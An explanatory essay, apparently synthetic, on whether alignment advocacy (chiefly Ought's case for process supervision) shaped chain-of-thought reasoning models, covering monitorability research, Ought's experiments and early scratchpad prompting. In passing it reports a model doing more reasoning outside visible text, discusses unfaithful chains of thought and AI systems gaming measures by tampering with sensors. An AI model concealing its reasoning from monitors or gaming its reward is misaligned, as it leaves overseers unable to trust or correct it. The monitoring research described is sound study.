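# Safety Advocacy for Visible Step-by-Step Reasoning and Its Influence on Reasoning Models

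## What visible reasoning is, and how a claim of influence can be tested

A chain of thought is the text that a language model writes as intermediate reasoning before it gives its answer. Most leading AI systems now write one, sometimes pages long, when asked to do something like find a proof or repair a program. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) describes these systems, which had spread since late 2024, as models that "show their working".

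Some researchers in AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend, had wanted something like visible reasoning for years for safety reasons. Ought, a nonprofit research lab, argued that developers should build AI from steps that humans can understand and should supervise those steps directly. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), another nonprofit, wanted models whose thoughts people could read. Meanwhile, other researchers who wanted higher scores found that models did better at arithmetic when they wrote intermediate results in what was at first called a scratchpad. Written steps make a model more capable whoever recommends them, so these researchers may have arrived at a similar method without the safety advocates' influence. How much they owed to the advocates is a historical question.

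### How a model writes, and what written steps add

A language model reads and produces tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Nearly all current models use an architecture called the transformer, and *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) describes how it generates text. The model turns each input token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a fixed stack of layers. In each layer, every position takes in information from earlier positions, an operation called attention, and the layer then transforms each position's result separately. The model uses the last vector at the top of the stack to produce one new token. The system appends that token to the input and runs the whole stack again, repeating this step to build a reply. If w is the text so far and F(w) is the next token the model produces, each step turns w into w·F(w),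 where the dot means "followed by".

A model runs every token through the same number of layers, whether the token is easy or hard, and within a single pass information only moves up. The model can get a result from its upper layers back to its lower layers only by writing a token that the next pass reads. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) therefore describes the chain of thought as a form of working memory.

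A small problem shows the difference. Start with 3; four times over, square the number and keep only the last two digits. A model that has to answer at once must produce "21" as its next output. All four squarings have to happen inside the stack, each in a higher layer than the one before, since each needs the previous result. A model that may write steps can put down:

- 3² = 9
- 9² = 81
- 81² = 6561, keep 61
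- 61² = 3721, keep 21

When the model reaches the last line, the number 61 is already part of its input, so it can use all its layers for one squaring. A large model might fit four rounds into its layers without writing anything, but as far as anyone knows, it could not do four thousand rounds with a much larger modulus that way.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, proved that written steps expand the range of problems a transformer with a fixed number of layers and fixed numerical precision can solve. Without them, it can solve only problems in a class called AC⁰, which a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates can settle in a fixed number of stages, however long the input. This class excludes even the problem of deciding whether a string of zeros and ones contains more ones than zeros. With T written steps, and vectors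 whose size grows with the logarithm of the input length, the transformer can solve any problem that a circuit of T gates can solve. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, found that a number of steps growing only with the logarithm of the input length adds little. A number proportional to the length adds new ability, if standard conjectures in complexity theory hold, and a polynomial number lets the transformer solve exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time.

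Such theorems concern what a transformer could compute with ideal settings, which training may not find. Li and colleagues therefore also trained transformers on four tasks with synthetic data. Theorists believe that three of the tasks, including iterated squaring, cannot be done in parallel. On these, models without written steps needed a very large number of layers or failed outright, while models with written steps succeeded once they had more than a small number of layers. The fourth task, modular addition, is easy to do in parallel, and a few layers were enough.

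Still, models have become able to do more reasoning without writing it down. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for models the institute had tested earlier was about 6 minutes. Both figures are estimates of difficulty, but the gap is large enough that a claim that "the model has to write this down" applies only to a particular model at a particular date.

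### How developers train and judge the reasoning

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token in a vast body of mostly human text, and later train it with reinforcement learning. The model makes many attempts at a task, a scoring rule gives each attempt a number called the reward, and the training procedure adjusts the model so that highly rewarded attempts become more likely. For arithmetic, the reward can come from checking the answer against a key. Where there is no key, developers often use a reward model, a separate model trained to score outputs or single steps. They can also use it to pick the best of several answers.

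A reasoning model is a language model that developers have trained, mostly by reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of thought before answering. OpenAI's o1, from 2024, is the best-known early example. *Investigating CoT Monitorability in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes the usual output as having two parts. The reasoning, with its false starts and self-corrections, appears between a pair of special markers, and a tidier answer follows. Because the parts are separate, developers can reward or show one without the other.

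Outcome supervision gives a model training feedback only on its final result, while process supervision gives feedback on each reasoning step. Suppose a model working on the squaring problem writes "81² = 6461, keep 61" on its third line. The square is wrong, but the last two digits happen to be right, and the model goes on to the correct answer, 21. Outcome supervision gives this attempt full marks, while process supervision marks that line as an error.

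Korbak and colleagues use "process supervision" more broadly, for any training that acts directly on the reasoning, including pressure to keep it short or free of offensive content. They think such pressure could make the text a poorer guide to how the model reaches its decisions, though they also say it could teach models to reason more safely. Researchers who want people to grade every step and researchers who want the reasoning left alone may both describe their aim as readable reasoning, even though they are asking for nearly opposite things.

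Legibility is how easily a human can read and follow the written reasoning. Faithfulness is how far that reasoning reflects what actually produced the answer. A model that had memorised the answer 21, and then wrote out four correct squarings it had not used, would have produced a legible but unfaithful chain of thought. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* that nobody can measure faithfulness directly, because nobody can fully interpret a model's internal computation as reasoning. They instead measured legibility and coverage, which is whether the text contains all the steps a reader would need to reach the same answer. A complete derivation in a language the user does not know scores zero for legibility but can still score full marks for coverage.

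Across five reasoning models, average legibility ranged from about 97 to nearly 100 percent of the maximum, and coverage from about 95 to 99 percent. The test conditions favored high scores, because Emmons and colleagues used only hard questions that the models had answered correctly and did not look for models that deliberately conceal their reasoning. They work at Google DeepMind, and their grader, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, was also one of the models tested. A second Google model gave similar grades.

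Monitorability is how well an observer can predict or detect a model's behaviour by reading its chain of thought. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines the word more broadly, to include evidence from a system's actions and outputs. Monitorability demands less than faithfulness in one respect, because a partial record of the reasoning is enough if it reveals the misbehaviour. Legibility alone does not ensure monitorability, because a model could write clearly but leave out what its overseers need to know.

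### Three design decisions

Anyone who builds a reasoning model has to settle three matters that public discussion often runs together.

One choice is whether the model writes out its reasoning at all. It could instead answer straight away or use latent reasoning, which is multi-step reasoning carried out in the model's internal activations rather than in text. Researchers have built experimental architectures for latent reasoning. The argument about layers and working memory bears mainly on this choice, and it is enough reason for a developer with no interest in safety to choose text.

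Developers also choose how training rewards the reasoning. They can score only the answers, score every step for correctness, or add penalties for length, style or content. The choice depends on cost as well as principle, because competent judgements on thousands of separate steps are more expensive than an answer key.

The remaining decision is what to do with the text after the model produces it. Companies differ in what they show. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of governance mechanisms, reports that Anthropic can return the raw reasoning to callers, that OpenAI exposes only summaries, and that Google displays the full text in one of its consoles but withholds it from programs that call the model. Developers can also monitor the text, whether or not users see it. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) describes it as common to have a second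 language model review an agent's actions, its chain of thought or both. Developers can also keep judgments of the text out of the reward used in training. The *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends a version of this as a norm: other things equal, developers should prefer not to train the reasoning to "look nice".

A company's decision about who sees a model's reasoning can affect its decision about what to reward in training. Korbak and colleagues decline to recommend that companies show the raw reasoning to users, because a company that does so may then feel pressure to train the text to look safe. Still, these decisions can have different origins. A company might adopt written reasoning to raise its benchmark scores, reward only answers because they are easy to check, and then let its safety staff decide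 who reads the text. In that case, safety advocates would have influenced how the company monitors the reasoning but not its decision to adopt written reasoning.

### Five tests of influence

Advocacy influenced a design if developers would otherwise have built something different, built it later, or used it for a different purpose. Nobody can rerun history to check this, so the available evidence is indirect. Each of the five tests below can suggest influence where there was none.

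The simplest test is timing. Advocacy that came after a decision cannot have caused it, so dates can refute a claim of influence, but they cannot confirm one because many things precede any decision. The test is hard to apply because companies decide in private and the public sees only releases. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), places the first results that gave him and his colleagues confidence in scaling up reasoning models in mid-2023, more than a year before the release of o1. His account is a recollection from three years later, but it shows how far apart a decision and a release can be. For example, an essay from January 2024 urging labs to let models think in text would pass a test based on o1's release date, even though it came after those results.

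Documented contact includes citations, money, and staff who moved from an advocacy group to a developer. It shows that an idea had a route into the company, but not whether anyone acted on it. Citations are the weakest form, because a team might finish its experiments, come across an alignment essay that recommended the same method, and cite it out of courtesy, which would be a false positive. Even close contact can go with an outcome the advocates did not want. Pachocki, with Korbak and others, co-authored the paper that asks developers to track monitorability. In September 2026, safety researchers said that the Astra model from Pachocki's company was doing less of its reasoning in visible text, according to *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026).

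A developer's stated motive is good evidence when someone recorded it before the decision, or when it does not make the developer look good. Most public statements come later and list several benefits together. The *OpenAI o1 System Card* (OpenAI, 2024) connects written reasoning both with complex problem-solving and with the prospect of monitoring what a model is thinking. Readers cannot tell from such a list which benefit led to the decision. A company that adopted written steps because they raised its scores, then praised them in the launch document as easy to audit, could be mistaken for one influenced by safety advocacy.

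A further test is whether the design kept what the advocates asked for. They usually wanted something more specific than reasoning in text, such as human-understandable subtasks or a chain of thought that nobody trains to look good. If the specific feature is missing, any influence was at most partial. If it is present, the strength of the evidence depends largely on whether the developer gave something up to keep it. Korbak and colleagues note that models tend to use the chain of thought much as humans use language, because they learned from human language. A developer who had never heard of the advocates could therefore produce the plain-English reasoning they asked for, which would be a false positive. The evidence would be much stronger if a developer had turned down a more efficient architecture to keep the reasoning readable.

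The last test is whether developers who had no contact with the advocates built the same thing. If they did, the advocacy was not necessary for it, and the case for influence elsewhere is weaker. Influence is still possible, because one lab may have been persuaded by an argument while another reached the same design by following its benchmark scores. Independence is also hard to establish in a field that publishes so much. The second lab may have copied the first, in which case its design is little evidence of what would have happened without the advocates. If no developer without contact built the same thing, that suggests influence, unless the lab that had contact was also the only one with enough computing power to try.

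## Ought's case for supervising process instead of outcomes

Ought's proposal grew out of iterated amplification, a training scheme that alignment researcher Paul Christiano developed at OpenAI. Christiano wanted AI to do work that takes a person months or years. Developers can collect hardly any examples of work that long, but many of ten-minute tasks, so he suggested building the long work out of short pieces.

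The scheme alternates two operations:

1. **Amplification.** A person, H, takes on a hard question with the help of several copies of the current model, A₀. H hands each copy a subquestion and combines the replies.
2. **Distillation.** Developers train a new model, A₁, to give directly the answer that H and the copies reached together.

H then works with copies of A₁, and the process repeats, with Aₙ₊₁ = Distill(Amplify(H, Aₙ)). If H always asks two subquestions, n rounds correspond to a tree with 2ⁿ questions at the bottom. Ten rounds give about a thousand, and twenty give more than a million.

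A commenter on Goldhaber and Evans's *Solving Math Problems by Relay* says that the scheme has to preserve the model's good intentions as it scales up, and that the result has to be about as capable as AI trained in other ways, or developers will use those instead. Another commenter recalls that each unit in the tree was supposed to spend all its computation on the question it received and pass its messages in plain English where an operator could read them. Readable intermediate text was therefore part of the design years before reasoning models existed, although its role was to carry messages between separate units.

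Ought, which Andreas Stuhlmüller founded, studied the question of capability through factored cognition, which means splitting a hard task into small subtasks that can each be done and checked on their own. Ought (2018) said in a July progress update that it aimed to find out whether agents who "don't know the big picture" can answer difficult questions together. The language models of 2018 were too weak to test this, so people stood in for them.

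### What happened when people tried it

Goldhaber and Evans ran the loosest version. Between September and November 2018, 103 volunteer programmers worked on 40 mathematical puzzles from the website Project Euler. Each programmer had ten minutes with a puzzle before passing notes and code to someone new. One of these programmers working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per puzzle. The relays solved four of the 40 puzzles in 48 hours of combined work.

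Only 25 of the puzzles drew more than five people, so many never had a fair trial. The longest chain, of 41 people, still failed, with a mistake in one line of its code. Nobody could both understand the program and find the mistake in ten minutes, so it survived to the last player. One player recalled spending a whole turn reading a ten-page document, but made good progress when somebody had left a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. Goldhaber and Evans drew few conclusions, because the choice of puzzles, the software and the players' inexperience could each explain the poor results.

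Ought's other experiments were more structured. In late 2018 it ran seven one-hour sessions on Mosaic, a web application that arranges questions in a tree. Each session had seven to ten participants from OpenAI, MIRI and similar organisations. They mostly answered reading-comprehension questions from the SAT, an American college entrance test, and usually had 90 seconds for each piece of work. In December, Ought (2018) reported that a question that takes one person 5 to 10 minutes took the group at least one to two hours, and the groups finished only a few. Ought concluded that factored cognition seemed "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard".

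In March 2019 Ought switched from having participants split up the work of producing an answer to having them split up the work of judging which of two existing answers was better. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) gives several reasons for the change. Checking an answer can be easier than producing one, as with a Sudoku, and the trees of subtasks needed to produce answers had become enormous. Ought also wanted to use systems trained end to end, meaning all at once towards a final result, wherever people could evaluate their outputs. Three years later it argued for avoiding such training as far as possible.

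In the new experiments, a judge had to decide what a reviewer thought of a music album but could read no more than 650 characters. Two experts had read the whole review, one honest and one trying to trick the judge, and neither could misquote it. The judge could ask up to six questions, and a different judge evaluated each pair of replies, facing the same problem one level down. One tree of questions grew for more than two months without reaching an answer, by which time 22 people had completed 195 assignments on 42 subquestions. Ought had hoped that good questioning strategies would emerge as people played to win, but they did not, and its staff decided to devise the strategies themselves.

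Ought described its last and most careful published experiment with human judges in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020). The experiment used short arguments about film reviews. An expert read a review and wrote a claim that was clearly true or clearly false, then supported it with subclaims and quotations. Another expert added quotations as rebuttals. Judges who had not read the review each rated a single step, and the method accepted the claim only if every step passed.

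Across 49 arguments and 2,722 judgements, the method accepted 10 of 24 true claims and 1 of 25 false ones when the arguments had two levels, an accuracy of 69 percent. Accuracy was 65 percent with one level and 55 percent when judges saw only the claim. These figures overstate the method's accuracy because the researchers chose the cut-offs after seeing the data. Three other settings gave 67, 59 and 55 percent, and rejecting every claim would have been 51 percent accurate.

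The errors are more informative than the scores. One false claim held that a film was about high-school activists. The supporting quotations called the characters "rich kids" and "brats", which looks like decent evidence to someone who sees nothing else. The full review makes clear that they are immature adults, but no short quotation proves it. Under one setting the method accepted nine false claims, and in eight of those cases judges had overlooked that some key evidence was missing, which is hard to notice when each person sees only one step.

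Evans (2020) announced these results on the forum LessWrong in *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments*. Wei Dai, a long-standing participant in alignment debates, later asked there whether this was the final report, since the experiments looked inconclusive and no more had followed, but got no reply there. When Ought made its general case two years later, it still had not demonstrated that small, isolated pieces of human work can be combined to solve a hard problem.

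### The argument of April 2022

Stuhlmüller and Byun (2022) set out Ought's case in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*. Jungwon Byun had joined Ought as chief operating officer in 2019. The two wrote that the post contained almost no new ideas and credited any it did contain to Christiano and DeepMind researcher Jonathan Uesato.

Stuhlmüller and Byun arrange machine-learning systems on a spectrum. At one end, a process-based system consists of subtasks that people can understand, and people supervise its reasoning steps directly. At the other end, developers optimise an outcome-based system as a whole and supervise only its final results. A system can have parts with sensible names and still be outcome-based. MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, has three networks, one of which looks like a model of the world. Since training adjusts all three together to win games, that network need not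 contain anything a person would recognise as such a model. Stuhlmüller and Byun contrast this with the James Webb Space Telescope. Engineers had no record of similar telescopes to go by, but they expected it to unfold correctly in space because they understood each module and the plan that joined them.

Most real systems fall somewhere between supervising process and supervising outcomes. One of Ought's examples is WebGPT, an OpenAI model that answers questions by browsing the web. Its searches and extracts are recognisable steps, but it uses ratings of its final answers to learn which searches to make.

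Their main example of a good process is a literature review. Someone who wants to know whether to take iron supplements might:

1. Clarify the question: which kind of iron, which benefits, and what result would settle the decision.
2. Search for candidate papers.
3. Ask of each paper whether it addresses the question in a similar population, whether it is a randomised trial or an analysis of several, and whether its risk of bias is acceptable.
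4. Discard every paper that fails any of these checks.
5. Summarise what the remaining papers found.
6. If none remain, loosen the question and search again.

Suppose the system is working for someone with normal iron levels, and at step 3 it accepts a trial on patients with severe anaemia. A person supervising the process can see the entry "similar population: yes", mark it wrong and correct the component that made it. A person supervising outcomes sees a fluent summary that recommends iron, and could rate how convincing it is or wait some years to see how the user's health turns out.

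Stuhlmüller and Byun base their argument about capabilities on that wait. Outcome data are hard or impossible to get for forecasts over decades, for policy and for alignment research itself. They are plentiful for holding people's attention, persuading them in short conversations or designing toxic molecules. If developers can train AI only where outcomes come quickly, it will improve at these tasks sooner than at the ones that would help society handle AI. Breaking a long task into short ones lets people demonstrate and grade each piece today. The argument depends on factored cognition working for such long tasks, which the experiments had not settled.

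Their other argument is that supervising process makes gaming less likely. Nobody can write down a complete objective such as "cause no side effects we would dislike if we understood them", so developers optimise for measures that cannot fully separate what seems good from what is good. A sufficiently capable system could raise its score more easily by tampering with sensors or corrupting institutions than by doing the work. If people instead chose each component because they had reasons to think it would fill its role, the system as a whole would not be optimised for such a score. Stuhlmüller and Byun call this "safety by construction". They add that small components with little memory have less room to hide extensive knowledge from their overseers.

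They then ask which kind of system is likely to win. They suggest that both are "attractors", arrangements that are hard to leave once they are in place. The pull towards outcomes comes from the fact that any system with meaningful parts can be improved by adjusting all the parts together to raise its overall performance, after which the parts no longer mean what they used to. The pull towards process depends on the system checking its own changes. One part proposes a change that would raise some score, and another rejects it because the components would lose their separate roles. Stuhlmüller and Byun admit that this attractor is much narrower, and that it assumes a fairly clear distinction between components with well-defined roles and components without them.

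They also concede that the history of machine learning counts against their approach. In computer vision and language processing, researchers began with structured systems and then replaced them with end-to-end training, which did far better. They call this "the bitter lesson", a phrase from an essay by the reinforcement-learning researcher Richard Sutton. DeepMind and OpenAI, they write, have better infrastructure for training on outcomes and prefer it even where it works worse. They conclude that if early advanced systems cause trouble, people may want to switch to supervising process for the most important uses, but can do so only if somebody has already learned how to build process-supervised systems well.

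### Elicit and iterated decomposition

Ought was trying to learn this with Elicit, a research assistant that searches academic papers and extracts answers from them. In April 2022, Ought described Elicit's architecture as based on supervising reasoning processes. But the part that answered questions about a paper was quite simple. A ranking model picked the paragraph that best matched the question, and a language model answered from that paragraph alone.

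In *Iterated Decomposition* (2023), Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues tried to improve on this. A developer starts with a minimal breakdown of the task, runs it on papers for which people have written correct answers, and traces each error to the step that caused it. The developer then splits that step further, gives it more context or changes its instructions, and tries again. To make the tracing practical, Ought wrote the Interactive Composition Explorer (ICE), free software that records every call to a language model and displays the calls as an expandable tree. When an answer is wrong, the developer can use the tree to check whether the program chose the wrong paragraph or misread the right one.

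They applied the method to randomised controlled trials in medicine and to papers on language processing, and measured accuracy on papers they had held back:

| Task | Elicit's existing method or simple baseline | After iteration |
|---|---|---|
| Did the trial use a placebo? | 71% | 98% |
| What was the placebo? | 25% | 65% |
| Which experiments does the paper report? | 40% | 70% |
| Which groups did each experiment compare? | 55% | 86% |
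| How well did participants keep to the treatment? | 53% | 70% |
| Questions about language-processing papers | 38% | 69% |

These are large gains, though some samples are small. The second row covers 20 trials, so the improvement is from 5 correct descriptions to 13. It is less clear that the gains support Ought's larger argument. For the placebo question, the team had written a decomposition that copied their own reasoning, listing the groups in the trial and then asking whether one received a placebo. They found from the traces that these steps had contributed almost nothing. Nearly all the improvement came from asking about every paragraph separately and pooling the answers. A crude search for words such as "placebo" and "open-label" scored 94 percent on the same question, though only 10 percent on describing the placebo.

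Reppert and colleagues say that their decompositions helped mostly because they got the model to use long documents better. That benefit shrinks as models learn to read long documents unaided. The developers also compared the program's answers with correct ones at every round. People inspected the steps, but they used outcome data to decide where to look and when to stop. The study therefore provides little evidence about supervising process in forecasting or policy, where nobody has the correct answers and Ought thought it mattered most.

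The team expected process supervision's advantage to be temporary. Models in 2022 were weak enough that complex tasks needed several model calls. The team wrote that without better infrastructure, outcome-based training would "eventually crush process supervision performance-wise".

### How this differs from one long chain of thought

A process-based system and a reasoning model can both produce a page of numbered steps, but the two work differently, as the placebo question shows.

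In Ought's design, a program sends each paragraph of the paper to a language model in a separate call, with the question of whether that paragraph mentions a placebo. Each call includes no other part of the paper. According to Ought's public question-and-answer session, *AMA: Ought* (2022), a typical reply might be a confidence level with the most relevant phrases. A further step combines the replies. If that step never receives the paper, the recorded replies are its only source of information about it, and a person can review all of that information by reading them.

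A reasoning model reads the whole paper and then chooses which steps to write. At each new word, it can use the paper, everything it has written so far, and results it computed at earlier words but never put into text. Its chain of thought can therefore be unfaithful. For example, a phrase in the title might determine the answer without appearing in any of the steps.

Ought also wanted to avoid training a system's components jointly for the final result. But outcome supervision of a reasoning model trains the single network that writes both the reasoning and the answer, so the model is an outcome-based system by Stuhlmüller and Byun's definition, however many steps it writes.

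| | Ought's decomposed system | One model, rewarded for its answer | One model, rewarded for each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the steps | Mostly the developer, in advance | The model, as it writes | The model, as it writes |
| What a step can draw on | Only what the program passes to it | The whole question and all earlier work | The whole question and all earlier work |
| What training feedback targets | Each component's own job | The final answer | Each written step |
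| Can people test a step alone? | Yes | Only by interrupting the model | Only by interrupting the model |

The last column shows process supervision as OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* uses the term. It has the same name as Ought's proposal and also favors judging steps, but it doesn't include the isolated components.

The designs can also be nested, with chain of thought used inside a single component. Reppert and colleagues list it among the ways to repair a weak component, alongside splitting the component further. The parts of the proposal specific to Ought are isolating the steps and not training them jointly.

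### Objections and replies

The comments on *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* begin with the claim that process-based systems could sustain themselves. One reader agreed that a system would stay modular if one of its components vetoed any loss of modularity, but asked why owners under strong pressure to optimise for results would install such a component. The reader thought modular systems might instead prevail because they are cheaper, since a company could train one vision network and reuse it in many robots. The reply was that owners have a selfish reason for caution, because a system trained on results alone may fail when conditions change, and nobody will know why. That is a real incentive, but it favours testing and monitoring at least as much as modular design, and Stuhlmüller and Byun had already conceded most of the point.

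Another commenter doubted that process-based systems are easier to check once they become complex. The commenter could probably predict the failures of a model optimised for a known result in a known environment better than those of an equally good program with thousands of handwritten lines. If so, people should use their limited supervision to specify the result. The comment has no reply on the page. ICE is a partial answer, since it lets a developer follow one error through thousands of calls. But it helps when the developer already knows that an answer is wrong, and the commenter was worried about failures that nobody has seen yet.

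Errors also accumulate. *Factored Cognition*, from the open research collective EleutherAI, reports that a language model made more mistakes on arithmetic problems as they became more deeply nested, because a correct answer requires every step to be correct. If each step is correct 98 percent of the time and errors are independent, a 50-step chain is correct about 36 percent of the time. Ought's remedy was to give the same subtask to several people or models and combine their answers. This removes random slips but does much less about mistakes that everyone makes for the same reason, as when the film-review judges failed to notice missing evidence.

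In the 2022 question-and-answer session, a reader asked Ought why the components would not themselves be misaligned, and whether a very capable collection of them would be dangerous anyway. Ought answered that it could use smaller models for the parts, and that people could more easily verify that each part did its job. It did not expect to eliminate end-to-end training, which it called machine learning's "magic juice", but thought that even a marginal reduction would help. Ought's claim is therefore that its approach makes systems safer to some degree, and that claim weakens as the individual components become more powerful.

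In *Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision"* (2023), alignment researcher Steven Byrnes illustrates this problem by imagining an AI asked to design a cheaper laser sensor for cars. It thinks and prints "Step 1 is to list the different technical approaches", then thinks again and prints step 1.1. The printed lines look like a process, but each is the outcome of hidden thinking. Calling this process-based struck him as "almost a shell game". People have a plan for supervising the printed lines, but they only hope that nothing else important is going on.

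Byrnes assesses in detail a version of process supervision that he attributes to Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. In it, the AI may think for hours in a sealed environment before it proposes an action. People audit a sample of the proposals before anyone carries them out, and training adjusts only the thinking since the previous proposal. Byrnes agrees that this prevents developers from accidentally rewarding the AI for gaining money or influence in the real world, because real-world consequences never enter the training signal. He still expects such an AI to form its own goals that extend beyond the next audit. He quotes Karnofsky's reply that this is possible but noticeably less likely than trouble from rewarding unintended outcomes.

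Byrnes feels more strongly about the loss of capability. An AI supervised this way is trained only to make its next proposal look good to an auditor. If it is designing an aeroplane and suggests asking a supplier at what temperature the factory tempers its steel bolts, an auditor who has not followed the project cannot tell whether this is the one useful question or one of a thousand that sound equally sensible. Finding out could mean redoing much of the work. Byrnes thinks the loss could be so large that very advanced AI of this kind would achieve nothing significant, although he allows that the models of 2023 might lose no capability or even gain some.

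Byrnes says he is not assessing Ought's version, which he takes to depend on limiting how much hidden computation happens between printed steps. He accepts that a language model may be able to do only so much thinking before it writes the next word. But he expects a trade-off there too, and doubts that a system whose hidden steps are small enough to be safe can work anything out. Ought's experiments give some support to his point about context, since the relay players could not find a one-line bug in ten minutes. They give less support to his pessimism about language models, which can read a long project history in seconds. He also warns that his conclusions assume a more brain-like kind of AI and may not carry over.

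### Money, people and what followed

Ought's funding came largely from people and institutions already worried about advanced AI. In 2018 it reported $225,000 over two years from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, and $10,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund. Its donors in 2019 included Christiano and Ben Delo, a founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX.

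It also had direct contact with the large AI laboratories. OpenAI staff took part in its experiments. In 2019 Jeff Wu, one of the researchers behind OpenAI's GPT-2, helped Ought fine-tune that model to break questions into subquestions. The resulting system answered about 30 percent of a set of multi-part web questions. Two years later Wu was lead author of *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, in which a version of GPT-3 summarised short sections of a book and then summarised the summaries. This was factored cognition in a working system, but the idea may not have come from Ought, since Christiano had also been at OpenAI. At DeepMind, Uesato commented on a draft of the April 2022 post, and by August Ought had named him as someone keen to advance factored cognition. Later that year he was lead author of a DeepMind paper comparing process and outcome feedback.

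Elicit outlasted the research programme. By August 2022, more than 45,000 people had tried it and about 10,000 used it each month, and Ought was experimenting with asking users for donations. Ought hoped Elicit would be an "existence proof" and that others would copy it out of self-interest, whether or not they cared about safety. In 2023, Elicit became a separate public benefit corporation led by Stuhlmüller and Byun.

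Ought clearly had ways to share its ideas with OpenAI and DeepMind before either published on process supervision. But the ideas travelled in both directions, and Ought says it took them largely from Christiano and Uesato. It added an argument for building systems from isolated components that nobody trains jointly for results. A model that reasons at length in a single context and learns from whether its answers are right has neither feature, so its visible steps alone are weak evidence that Ought influenced it.

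## How scratchpads and chain-of-thought prompting arose in capability research

Ought wanted readable steps so that people could supervise them. Over the same years, other researchers turned to written steps because neural networks kept getting school mathematics wrong. This work runs from a 2017 paper on algebra problems to the 2022 instruction "Let's think step by step", and some of it took place in a text adventure game.

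### Written solutions to algebra problems

In 2017, Wang Ling and colleagues at DeepMind published *Program Induction by Rationale Generation*, on training a network to solve algebra word problems. Solving such a problem takes a sequence of arithmetic operations, in effect a small program. A network that sees only questions and final answers has to guess the program, and the number of candidates grows enormously with each added operation. To guide the search, Ling and colleagues collected about 100,000 problems with rationales, which are step-by-step solutions written in words and formulas, and trained the network to produce a rationale before its answer.

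Their subtitle describes a system that can "solve and explain" such problems, so readable solutions were part of the appeal. But good rationales were hard to collect. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) complained that many problems in the dataset followed the same templates and that the written solutions had poor quality control. Even a later, corrected subset had inconsistencies in around 30 percent of its data. Much of the work over the next five years aimed to get the benefit of written steps from fewer or better examples.

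### AI Dungeon and the first users of GPT-3

OpenAI released its language model GPT-3 in 2020. Users could put a task in a prompt, the text that the model continues, and add a few solved examples instead of training the model for each task. This is called few-shot prompting. GPT-3 did well on many tasks this way but was poor at arithmetic.

In *NN Inner Monologue*, the independent writer Gwern Branwen describes a discovery made in July 2020 by early users of GPT-3, including players of AI Dungeon, a game in which the player types an action and a language model continues the story. GPT-3 failed most simple multiplication problems, but it could solve some of them if the user set up a fictional dialogue in which a character worked through the problem step by step. Gwern suggests that models answer immediately unless prompted to write out steps because people seldom show their working in the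 text that models learn to imitate.

Gwern's *'inner monologue (AI)' directory* lists several of these finds from 2020, including two Twitter posts from 17 July and threads on the anonymous message board 4chan. In the threads, players talked to Holo, a wise wolf from a Japanese fantasy series, and gave arithmetic problems to a character from a visual novel. Another user found that it helped to have GPT-3 add an "internal monologue" in parentheses. None of these were controlled experiments. Players could regenerate replies until they got one they liked, and they shared the successes.

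Zachary Robertson described a more deliberate attempt in the LessWrong post *You can probably amplify GPT3 directly* (2020). He wanted GPT-3 to add up the numbers in a list by recursion, which means taking off the first number and adding it to the sum of the rest. He first questioned the model until it described the steps. Then he ran two separate instances, one to return the first item of the list and the other to keep the running total. The full run worked after he twice regenerated a reply that was not an answer, though GPT-3 still struggled with large sums. One reader wondered how much the human was contributing by choosing the context. Another tried to reproduce such results and got nothing as impressive.

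Robertson called the first stage "factoring" and the second "amplification", and a commenter proposed adding a "distillation" step. These terms come from Christiano's scheme and Ought's experiments, which LessWrong readers had been discussing for years. Robertson's method also resembles Ought's design more than a modern chain of thought, because each instance handled one small task and had only the information he gave it. At least one of the people experimenting with stepwise prompts in 2020 therefore knew of alignment research. Robertson described his idea as "un-original", and claimed only that he knew of no earlier implementation.

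In 2021, Reynolds and McDonell studied prompting more systematically in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*. They argued that the usual tests, which put a few examples in the prompt, failed to show what GPT-3 could do, and that a well-written prompt without examples could work better. They suggested, among other things, opening the answer with a sentence about splitting the problem into steps, so that the model would spread its reasoning over many words before reaching a conclusion. Their stated aim was to probe models' capabilities more fully.

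### GSM8K and its verifiers

Cobbe and eleven colleagues at OpenAI returned to training and built GSM8K, a set of 8,500 school word problems that take between two and eight steps to solve. They instructed the people who wrote the problems to explain their working as much as possible. A bright middle-school student should be able to solve every problem, but GPT-3 could not, even after fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of the task. Cobbe and colleagues extrapolated from the models they had and estimated that fine-tuning alone would need a model of 10¹⁶ parameters, more than 50,000 times the size of GPT-3, to solve 80 percent of the problems. They therefore wanted a method that would work with smaller models.

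They trained a second model, the verifier, to recognise good solutions:

1. Fine-tune a generator on the written solutions, but only briefly, so that its attempts stay varied.
2. Have it write 100 solutions to each training problem, and label each one right or wrong by its final answer.
3. Train the verifier to predict that label from the problem and the solution.

At test time the generator produced 100 solutions and the system returned the one the verifier scored highest. For the largest GPT-3, this raised the share of problems solved from 33 to 55 percent, about the same gain as using a model 30 times bigger.

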